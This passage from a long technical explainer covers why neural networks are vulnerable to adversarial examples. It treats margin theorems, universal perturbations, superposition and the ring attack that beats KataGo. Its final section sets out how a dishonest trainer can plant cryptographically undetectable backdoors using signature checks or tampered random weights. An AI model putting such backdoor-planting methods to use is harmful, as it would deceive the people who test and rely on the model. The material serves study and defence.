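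A negative neuron that starts below its threshold might produce no output during the first part of this movement. The proof therefore splits the perturbation into two steps. The first brings all negative neurons up to their threshold, which takes little movement because their inputs cannot be far below zero. The second continues along $-u$, and all of this further movement lowers the output. The negative neurons are also strong enough as a group, because otherwise the network could not have given the negative training points a margin of 1. For a negative point, the attacker moves along $+u$ instead.

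With $m$ training points, the perturbation has length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$, where $c$ is the share of the rarer class, so this bound shrinks as the number of training points grows. The points need not be exactly orthogonal, but $m$ can be at most $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$, where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different points.

This result does not depend on the number of hidden neurons or the starting weights. The direction $u$ depends only on the training data, so the same perturbation works on every network of this kind that gradient flow could produce from that data. This matches earlier observations that, in real networks, one perturbation can work on many inputs and adversarial examples transfer between separately trained models.

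### A hundred clusters in 10,000 dimensions

The 2022 theorem covers only the training points, and there must be fewer of them than dimensions, so a network might fit them by memorising. Frei and colleagues removed both restrictions. In their setting the data form $k$ clusters, each with one label, and every point is a cluster mean of length $\sqrt{d}$ plus random noise. The means must be nearly orthogonal, but there can be many more training points than dimensions. About $k\ln^2 d$ points are enough, which is roughly 8,500 for 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions.

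They show that the trained network classifies new points correctly with high probability, even if it has far more weights than training points, so overfitting is not the cause of its weakness. The network has learned the correct label for every cluster, but a small step along $u$, now the signed sum of the cluster means, still flips the label it gives to nearly all new points.

A linear classifier shows where the size of this step comes from. Take 50 positive and 50 negative clusters with exactly orthogonal means and negligible noise, and classify each point by the sign of $u^{\top}x/d$. This score is +1 at every positive mean and −1 at every negative one. The weight vector $u/d$ has length $\sqrt{k/d} = 0.1$, so a step of length 10 along $-u$ moves a positive mean to the boundary. The score is a non-robust feature in the sense used in the earlier experiments, because it predicts the label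 perfectly but a small change to the input can reverse it.

The step of length 10 lowers the score by 0.1 per unit of length by using all 100 clusters at once. It lowers the component along the point's own mean by only 1, or 1% of its length, and changes the component along every other mean by the same amount. A random step of length 10 would typically shift the score by about 0.01, so a tester who adds random noise would see almost no change in the score.

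A robust network exists for the same data. Frei and colleagues construct it with one neuron per cluster, each with weights $w_j = 4\mu_j/d$ and a bias of −2, where $\mu_j$ is the cluster's mean. In this example, an attacker needs a step of 50 to bring the network's output to zero. Only one neuron is active near any point, so the attacker cannot add up small effects from the others. For noisy clusters in general, the theorem guarantees that the required step is at least $\sqrt{d}/8$, which is 12.5 here.

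The trained network's performance in this example depends on constants that the theorems' main statements omit. The table lists the constants derived from the proofs for the noise-free case.

| Change to a positive cluster mean | Length |
|---|---|
| Reaching the mean of another cluster | 141 |
| Bringing the robust network's output to zero | 50 |
| Bringing the linear classifier's output to zero | 10 |
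| Bringing the trained network to zero, by the proof of Vardi and colleagues | at most 20 |
| Bringing the trained network to zero, by the proof of Frei and colleagues | at most 121 |

If the training set contains each mean once, the 2022 proof applies and guarantees that the trained network is clearly weaker than the robust one. (The rounded bound at the end of that paper would give 509, because it covers the worst case of every quantity at once.) The 2023 proof covers noisy clusters and unseen points, but its constants are much looser, so at this size it does not show that training ends at a worse network than the robust one. With 1,000 clusters, the most its assumptions allow in 10,000 dimensions, the guarantee improves to about 44, just below 50. The theorem mainly describes what happens as problems grow. The flipping step shrinks relative to the distance between clusters like $1/\sqrt{k}$,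 while the robust network's tolerance stays at a fixed fraction of this distance.

Frei and colleagues also compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. If the clusters are tight, both classify new points correctly. But an input must move about halfway to another cluster, some 71 units in the example, before the nearest-neighbour rule changes its label, so a method that only stores the data would be more robust than the trained network.

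### How far the theorems reach

The assumptions are strict. With 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, the inner product of two means can be at most 9, whereas two random vectors of this length typically have an inner product of around 100. The noise also has to stay below about 0.0024 per input value, while the values of the means are typically around 1. Photographs are far from meeting these assumptions, because they share colours, lighting and backgrounds, and pictures of one class vary a great deal.

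The assumptions also imply that a linear classifier using only the direction $u$ can separate the classes almost perfectly. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their result holds with many more clusters, when no linear boundary can separate the classes. Whether it holds for deeper networks is also an open question.

To test cases outside their theorem's assumptions, Vardi and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. The largest runs used about 31,600 points in 1,000 dimensions, far more than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the points ended up within 10% of the smallest margin. A single perturbation, added or subtracted depending on the point's label, flipped the network's classification of all of these points and was much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$. Increasing the number of hidden neurons from 100 to 8,000 barely changed its length.

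These experiments support the conjecture that the limit on the number of points comes from the proof technique, but their conditions were very different from ordinary training. The labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them. The researchers also trained the networks until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, to get close to the end point that the theory describes. Practical training never gets close to that point.

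*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence for the mechanism. It proves that, on clustered data, gradient descent makes each hidden neuron's weights an average of the cluster centres instead of assigning neurons to separate centres. An attacker can then move an input against that average, much as in the 100-cluster example. The paper's experiments found this averaging on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. These results make it more plausible that the theorems apply in practice, but they do not show how much of a large image classifier's weakness comes from averaging.

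### Universal perturbations in image networks

Researchers knew about such shared directions before anyone had a theorem. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, describes how to compute a single pattern that changes a network's answer on most images it is added to. The algorithm goes through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern doesn't change the network's answer on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would, then shrinks the pattern back to the allowed size.

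They measured the fooling ratio, the share of images whose label changes, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For CaffeNet and VGG-F, two classifiers of the time, one pattern changed more than 90% of the labels. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), patterns limited to 4% of the image's norm, or length, achieved fooling ratios of around 80% or more. By comparison, the step of 10 in the 100-cluster example is 10% of the input's length.

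*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reports a different method for computing a universal perturbation, which reached a fooling rate of 56% with a pattern computed from only 16 images. Sixteen images can't represent 1,000 classes, so the pattern must exploit something the network does on photographs in general.

The measured patterns only partly match the theorems. In the two-class theorems, the attacker subtracts the perturbation from positive points and adds it to negative ones, so one fixed change flips only one of the classes. The measured patterns work with the same sign on nearly all images, though 1,000 classes allow many more wrong answers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that a network has many universal perturbations. They got five similar but not identical ones by processing the same images in different orders.

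Transfer between networks is also weaker than in the theory. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that a pattern made for the network VGG-16 fooled five other networks at least 56% of the time. If the direction depended only on the data, as it does for the small networks in the theorems, the pattern should work almost as well on the other networks, so the architecture evidently matters too. But 56% is still far too high for the weakness to be a quirk of one network, and in the 2017 experiments a network was sometimes fooled more often by a pattern made for another network than by its own.

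A universal perturbation is the closest thing in a cleanly trained network to a backdoor trigger, because it is one fixed pattern that works on nearly any input. Some planted backdoors have a secret key that works the same way, but anyone with access to the network and a few images can compute a universal perturbation. There is also no sign of a separate component that responds to the perturbation, which in the theorems works through all the neurons that classify ordinary points.

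### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition account begins inside the network. Researchers often describe a layer's activations as a sum of features, where each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and a strength $a_i$. The activations are then $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. To read off the strength of feature $j$, later layers can take the inner product with its direction:

$$v_j^{\top}h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_i^{\top}v_j$$

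If the directions are at right angles, the second term is zero. But a two-dimensional layer has room for only two such directions. It can store three features by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these have an inner product of −0.5, so the reading for the first feature is $a_1 - 0.5a_2 - 0.5a_3$.

As long as only one feature is present at a time, the network recovers all three from two numbers without error. For example, if the first feature has strength 1 and the others 0, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros.

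Suppose a later layer treats the first feature as present whenever its reading is above 0.5. With three separate dimensions, an attacker would have to lower $a_1$ from 1 to 0.5. In the two-dimensional layer, the attacker only has to lower $a_1$ to 0.75 and raise $a_2$ and $a_3$ to 0.25, which makes the reading 0.75 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.5. No feature has to change by more than 0.25, half the change needed with separate dimensions, because raising the two irrelevant features also lowers the reading.

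With more features, each one's contribution can be much smaller. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. If 1,000 directions are spread as evenly as possible through 512 dimensions, two of them overlap by about 0.03, which hardly matters when only a few features are active. But an attacker who shifts 999 of the features by 0.03 each, always in the harmful direction, changes the reading of the remaining feature by more than 0.9. With random signs, the same shifts would typically change it by about 0.03.

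Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why many tiny pixel changes add up. Here the changes are to features, and they matter only because the features share dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* similarly distinguishes ordinary inputs from attacks. Most features are inactive on natural inputs and interference stays small, while an attacker can activate combinations of features that natural data never contain.

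The toy calculation leaves out the step from pixels to features, and someone attacking an image classifier can change only the pixels. Superposition explains why a small change to many features has a large effect. It doesn't explain why an invisible change to the pixels can change so many features at once, which depends on the layers in between.

### Measuring vulnerability as superposition forms

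*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, tests this idea on small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it. The researchers control how sparse the features are, or how rarely each is active. When features are often active, the network stores only as many as it has dimensions. As they become rarer, interference causes less error, and the network begins to store more features than it has dimensions.

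Vulnerability to adversarial examples rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The geometry gives a reason to expect this. If the feature directions are spread evenly, the squared effect of the worst small change on a reading equals the number of features divided by the number of dimensions. In the example with three features in two dimensions, it is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5.

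By this formula, superposition strengthens an attack only modestly when the total length of the change is limited. For 1,000 evenly spread features in 512 dimensions, the worst change has about 1.4 times the effect it would have without overlap. A larger factor requires many more features per dimension, or a separate limit on each feature, as in the ResNet-18 calculation. Nobody knows how many features a real classifier stores, so the effect in practice is hard to estimate.

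Elhage and colleagues were also cautious because there were already convincing explanations of adversarial examples that did not involve superposition. They predicted from their own explanation that robust networks should perform worse, because they have to give up superposition and represent fewer features. Adversarially trained networks are in fact less accurate on clean images, but the non-robust features account predicts this too, so the observation does not help to choose between the two explanations.

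In the toy networks, changing sparsity changed both superposition and vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), concluding from three experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18 that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Their account also explains why perturbations look like noise to people. The attack changes many features that are related to the target only by overlapping with it, so the resulting perturbation need not resemble anything.

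The evidence from the ResNet is harder to interpret than the evidence from the toy models, where the experimenters know every feature. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features. If so, the training itself would reduce superposition. Finding less superposition in a robust ResNet is therefore weak evidence that superposition made the original network vulnerable to adversarial examples.

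The weakness also does not require superposition. In the example with 100 clusters, the 100 orthogonal means lie in 10,000 dimensions, and the hidden layer can be arbitrarily wide. The network has room to keep the clusters apart, but gradient flow still leads to neurons that mix them. More dimensions might reduce interference between stored features, but they would not remove the pull towards small weights. In both accounts, the network responds weakly to many directions at once, and an attacker uses all of these directions together, whereas ordinary inputs use one or a few at a time.

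### Changing the activation function or the training rule

If the weakness comes from how training chooses among networks that fit the data, changing that choice should help. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) changes it by replacing ReLU with a polynomial version. When each class consists of several subclasses, the neurons then tend to align with individual subclass centres. The resulting classifier is accurate on clean data and withstands any attack up to a constant radius.

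The likely reason is that a polynomial amplifies large inputs more than small ones. In the 100-cluster example, a neuron that averages 50 positive means has a cosine of only 0.14 with each of them, against 1 for a neuron that points at a single mean. Under ReLU, the first neuron's response to a point is 14% of the second's, which is still efficient because the neuron serves 50 clusters. Cubing the responses reduces this to about 0.3%, and giving each cluster its own neuron becomes more efficient. On real data sets, shallow networks with the new activation were also much more robust than those with ReLU. This may not carry over to deep networks, which can mix features again in every layer.

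Li, Pan and colleagues argue that more detailed labels can also make networks more robust. In the 100-cluster example, this could mean labelling each training point with its cluster instead of +1 or −1. A network that has to tell the clusters apart can no longer treat all the positive ones as a single average. For photographs, someone would first have to decide which subclasses to use.

Adversarial training changes the loss. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies it for logistic regression, a linear classifier, with an attacker who can change each input value by a limited amount. The paper proves that gradient descent with large steps then moves towards the robust max-margin direction, the one with the largest margin after the attacker's change. Earlier proofs covered only step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of dimensions, which are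 far too small to use.

The result for logistic regression shows that a different training rule can shift the implicit bias towards robustness, but a linear classifier can gain little from this. For the 100 clusters, no linear boundary can be further than 10 from all the means. To withstand a step of 50, a network needs hidden neurons that respond to single clusters, and the logistic regression result does not show that adversarial training would produce them.

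## A weakness in a superhuman Go program that nobody planted

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beats KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in nearly every game but loses to human amateurs. KataGo had this weakness even though it learned by playing against itself, which is already something like adversarial training because the opponent improves along with the program and exploits its mistakes.

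Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures all its stones. At the end, the player who controls more of the board wins.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network's policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and its value head estimates the chance of winning. The search uses both to explore continuations, and its size is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. Over about 57 million training games, the policy head learned to imitate the moves the search favored, and the value head learned to predict the winner. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that above 128 visits per move it plays better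 than any human.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a new, much smaller network in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, unlike in self-play, where both sides learn. The new network trained only on its own moves. It searched before each move, at 600 visits, and used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not read its weights or compute gradients through it.

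The new network started from random weights, so at first it would have lost every game against the full-strength program. It first played against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. After reaching the latest version, it played against KataGo with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

In the first training run, the opponent learned to exploit a loophole in how games end. A Go game stops when both players pass, and KataGo without search often passed too early. On average, its network predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The opponent won 99.9% of these games, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still matter, and the same opponent lost all 1,000 test games.

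They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different opponent, the cyclic adversary. Training it took about 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computing they estimate was used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of that estimate, already won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### Capturing a ring of stones

The cyclic adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that loops around and connects to itself. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary played White and started a small square group at move 20. This group was already dead by normal standards, meaning White could not save it from capture. KataGo's stones formed a ring around it, and White enclosed the ring from outside over more than 100 moves.

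KataGo could have saved the ring and won easily until move 189. Even someone who had played for a few months might have found the right move, but KataGo didn't play it, and the ring could no longer escape. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against KataGo without the passing patch:

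| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Each of the last two rows covers only 50 games, so the difference between them could be chance. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits. Each position was its last chance to win that game, and it still chose a losing move every time.

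The adversary partly gets around KataGo's search by inducing the decisive mistake further ahead of the capture. When KataGo played at ten million visits, the mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves when an earlier version of the adversary played KataGo at 1,600 visits.

The adversary is a weak Go player overall. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after playing over 2,300 games on the Go server KGS. But strong players can copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest bot available on KGS, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional would almost never lose with that advantage.

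### Why the network misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from nearby points, and information about a large group has to travel along its stones. In a ring, this information can return to where it started, and the network may be unable to distinguish liberties it has already counted from new ones. A ring with four liberties might then look as safe as one with eight. But KataGo also receives liberty counts as input, which were added to fix earlier mistakes with large groups, so the error would have to arise despite the correct count.

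To look for the cause inside the network, Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differ by about one stone. The ring is complete in one position, and the changed stone breaks it in the other. The best move and the state of every group are the same in both, and the scores differ by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

Layer 26 of the network has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. In two or three of them, activations across the entire board differed between the complete and the broken ring. The same channels differed when the researchers compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on ring positions. When the researchers moved an irrelevant stone with the ring already broken, these channels showed nothing unusual.

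The channels clearly respond to rings, but they may not cause the error. The two versions of KataGo begin to differ noticeably around layers 16 to 22, so layer 26 may only pass on a mistake made earlier. The analysis also covers only a handful of positions.

### Other Go programs

Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. Pelrine used the ring strategy to beat Leela Zero running at 100,000 visits per move, and other people have used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

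All these programs probably share two design choices, a convolutional network and training by self-play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and in one of them they changed the network to see whether the weakness would disappear.

### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers made the first attempt at a repair in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. Wu had prepared many of these by hand to show the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning when KataGo used search, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

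Tseng and colleagues also found new opponents that beat later versions of KataGo. One won without using rings, by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board position stopped it from recapturing. The developers added examples of this "gift" attack and of a newer ring attack to KataGo's training, which reduced the attacks' win rates to 0% and 3%, respectively, in the original test settings. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent, which used a larger, longer ring to win 75% of games against the updated program.

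For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary at 256 visits, but the next adversary usually found another ring that worked. The final KataGo still lost to the last adversary and to others that the researchers trained separately. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the network it started from.

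The third repair replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board within a single layer, so it might avoid the counting problem Wu describes. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. Even the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, and an adversary trained further against it won far more.

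The table shows how new opponents performed against each repaired program. The last column compares the compute used to train the opponent, including any earlier version it started from, with the compute used to train the program.

| Repaired program | Visits per move | New opponent's strategy | Opponent's win rate | Relative training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
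| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Ring with many exposed stones | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring with a small inner group | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

Most of the compute in the 467% figure went into training the original adversary. The extra training took about 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for the transformer itself.

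The repairs did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also point out that finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, so faster attack methods would allow many more rounds of training. But an amateur can defend against all of these ring attacks, usually by capturing the inner group in time. Against the ring with many exposed stones, the amateur only needs to avoid filling their own last liberty, for example by capturing one of those stones instead.

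The transformer's losses are evidence against any explanation based on convolution alone. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. If both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither is likely to build one, so the mistake rarely leads to a loss. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that it was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable on a set of ring positions from the original attack. Fixed positions are also an easier test than a newly trained opponent, since the first repair had already stopped the original adversary.

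### The ring as an unplanted trigger

Like a backdoor trigger, the ring makes a strong program fail in a way that ordinary games almost never reveal. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness before them. But the ring is a meaningful pattern that people can recognise and build on purpose. The attack also has no perturbation budget. The adversary plays legal moves throughout, and the resulting position can look nothing like a normal one.

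A poisoned network responds to its trigger because the trigger appeared many times in its training data. By contrast, rings are very uncommon in normal play, so self-play gave KataGo little training in judging them.

Wang and colleagues also had to search for the ring, whereas someone who plants a backdoor knows the trigger from the start. KataGo's developers could have run the same search before anyone attacked the program. Now that the ring is known, however, people can use it much like a leaked backdoor trigger against several programs, without access to their networks.

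### An ordinary failure to generalise

A simpler reading is that KataGo judges rings with the same learned rules it uses for other groups, and that these rules work in common positions but fail in a kind that was rare in its training. Other Go programs have made similar mistakes with very large groups and with ladders, which are long chases across the board that beginners learn to read.

The repair results fit this reading well, because KataGo learned to handle each ring it trained on but kept losing to variants that people treat as the same problem. The activation results give some support to a distinct mechanism, because the same few channels responded in several ring positions, but those channels could be part of how the network normally judges groups.

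Changing the activations directly would be a better test. A researcher could take a position with a complete ring, replace the unusual channels' values with those from the matching broken ring, and run the rest of the network. If this corrected KataGo's evaluation of many kinds of rings without affecting its ordinary play, a small part of the network would be responsible. If each kind of ring needed a different correction, a general failure to learn about rings would be more likely. Wang and colleagues compared activations but did not run this experiment.

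*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack, contrasts a program with one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove with one that has so many errors that a new opponent always finds another. So far the results look more like the second case, but ring positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's training games, and the nine-round repair began with a fully trained network. Training new networks from the start with different shares of varied ring positions could help to decide between the two cases by showing whether the weakness shrinks as rings become more common. The test would need newly trained opponents each time, because all three repaired programs already beat the original adversary in most games.

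## Planted backdoors that no efficient test can find

A search like the one that exposed KataGo's weakness can fail if someone has designed a weakness to be hard to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under some standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test detects.

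Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

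### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure, which returns a classifier $h$, with a dishonest one, which returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input into a nearby one that $\tilde h$ classifies differently. A tester $A$ receives a classifier from one of the two procedures and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored. The two kinds of classifier are computationally indistinguishable if every tester that runs in polynomial time satisfies

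$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, such as the length of a key. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ eventually shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. So a polynomial-time tester that wrongly flags 30% of honest classifiers must also flag almost exactly 30% of backdoored ones. The definition only covers what happens as $n$ grows, so it gives no guarantee for a network of one particular size.

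The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester can see. In the black-box setting, the tester chooses inputs and observes the outputs. In the white-box setting, it also has every weight and the training data. Both are settings for static detection. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger, because a tester with the weights can still query the model on any input.

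### A signature check added to any classifier

In a simplified version of the black-box construction, the attacker divides the input values into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit for each group. A small circuit added to the network checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even and compares the result with the secret bit. If all $n$ results match, the circuit overrides the classifier's answer. For any given input, the chance of this is $2^{-n}$, but the attacker can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one value per group. However, anyone who reads the network's weights can also read the secret bits and use the backdoor.

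Digital signatures remove this weakness. A signature scheme has a private key for signing any message and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures. Without the private key, no efficient algorithm can forge a signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of its choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

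The attacker treats each input as three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$, and a part $\sigma$ with room for a signature. The backdoored classifier is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To use the backdoor, the attacker leaves $w$ unchanged, sets $y$ to get the desired answer, and writes the signature of $(w,y)$ into $\sigma$. For a signature of $n$ bits, this changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input.

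The proof of undetectability is by contradiction. The original and backdoored classifiers give the same answer on every input that lacks a valid signature, so a tester can only tell them apart by submitting an input that has one. The tester doesn't have the private key, so they would have to forge a signature, which the assumption rules out. The same argument applies to someone who reads the backdoored network's code. The public key lets them check signatures but not make them, so they can't find an input on which the two classifiers differ.

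Reading the code reveals that the network contains a signature check, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable, but its triggers remain hidden. With adversarial examples, one can usually find the triggers but not the mechanism behind them.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a network made of three identical copies that decide by majority vote. If its units have hard thresholds, changing any single weight affects at most one vote, so the output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent does not change the weights. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working signature backdoor for image classification, but notes that checking the signatures takes a lot of computation.

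### Tampered randomness in random Fourier features

To hide the mechanism as well, Goldwasser and colleagues use random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\right)\right)$$

The trainer draws each entry of the vectors $g_i$ from a standard normal distribution and each $b_i$ uniformly from 0 to 1. These stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights $w_i$.

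A dishonest trainer first picks a secret vector $k$. It then draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution, in which the inner product $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is nearly always very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, −1.5 or 7.5. The rest of the training is honest. Adding $k$ to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of $\pi$, so

$$\cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+k\rangle+b_i)\right)\approx-\cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\right)$$

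Suppose the key is (3, 4) and one hidden unit has $g = (0.5, -0.25)$ and $b = 0$. For the input (0.2, 0.4), the inner product is 0 and the cosine is 1. Adding the key raises the inner product to 0.5, and the cosine becomes −1. The key flips the sign of the cosine in every hidden unit, so the weighted sum also changes sign, whatever the output weights are, unless it was already almost zero.

Untampered weight vectors form a round cloud, while tampered ones lie in thin parallel slabs, so researchers call the tampered distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If $k$ has length 20, the slabs are 0.05 apart, while the cloud has a standard deviation of about 1 in every direction. Someone who knew $k$ could plot the weights along it and see the slabs. In a direction unrelated to $k$, the tampered weights follow the usual bell curve, and their averages and correlations barely differ from those of untampered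 weights.

Finding the hidden direction is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient way to tell the slabs from an ordinary Gaussian cloud would give an efficient quantum algorithm for two such problems: estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a polynomial factor, and finding a full set of short independent vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of these problems is hard for quantum computers. Much quantum-resistant cryptography relies on the same kind of assumption.

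If a tester could tell backdoored networks from honest ones, it could also be used to determine whether a set of vectors came from the slabs. Someone could use the vectors as the $g_i$, run the ordinary training and give the tester the finished network. If the lattice assumption holds, no such tester exists, even one with access to all the weights and training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The attacker gives the random weights slightly more variance along a secret direction that involves only a few input values. Detecting this extra variance is an instance of sparse principal component analysis, which researchers also believe to be hard.

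The Fourier key is a universal perturbation. Adding it flips both classes, unlike the perturbation in the two-class theorems on ordinary training, and adding it again restores the original answer. Because the same key works on every input, anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can steal the key by subtracting one from the other. A backdoor that uses signatures avoids this weakness, because each signature is valid only for its own message and seeing many signed inputs does not help an observer make a new one.

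Both white-box constructions apply only to networks with a single hidden layer and random weights from a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the original work included no tests on a real architecture. Kalavasis and colleagues later extended white-box backdoors to a wider class of neural networks and to language models. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), their main tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong but still impractical way of scrambling programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to apply the idea to modern pre-trained image classifiers.

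### Four differences from natural adversarial examples

Goldwasser and colleagues list four ways in which their backdoors differ from natural adversarial examples. Some of these hold up better than others.

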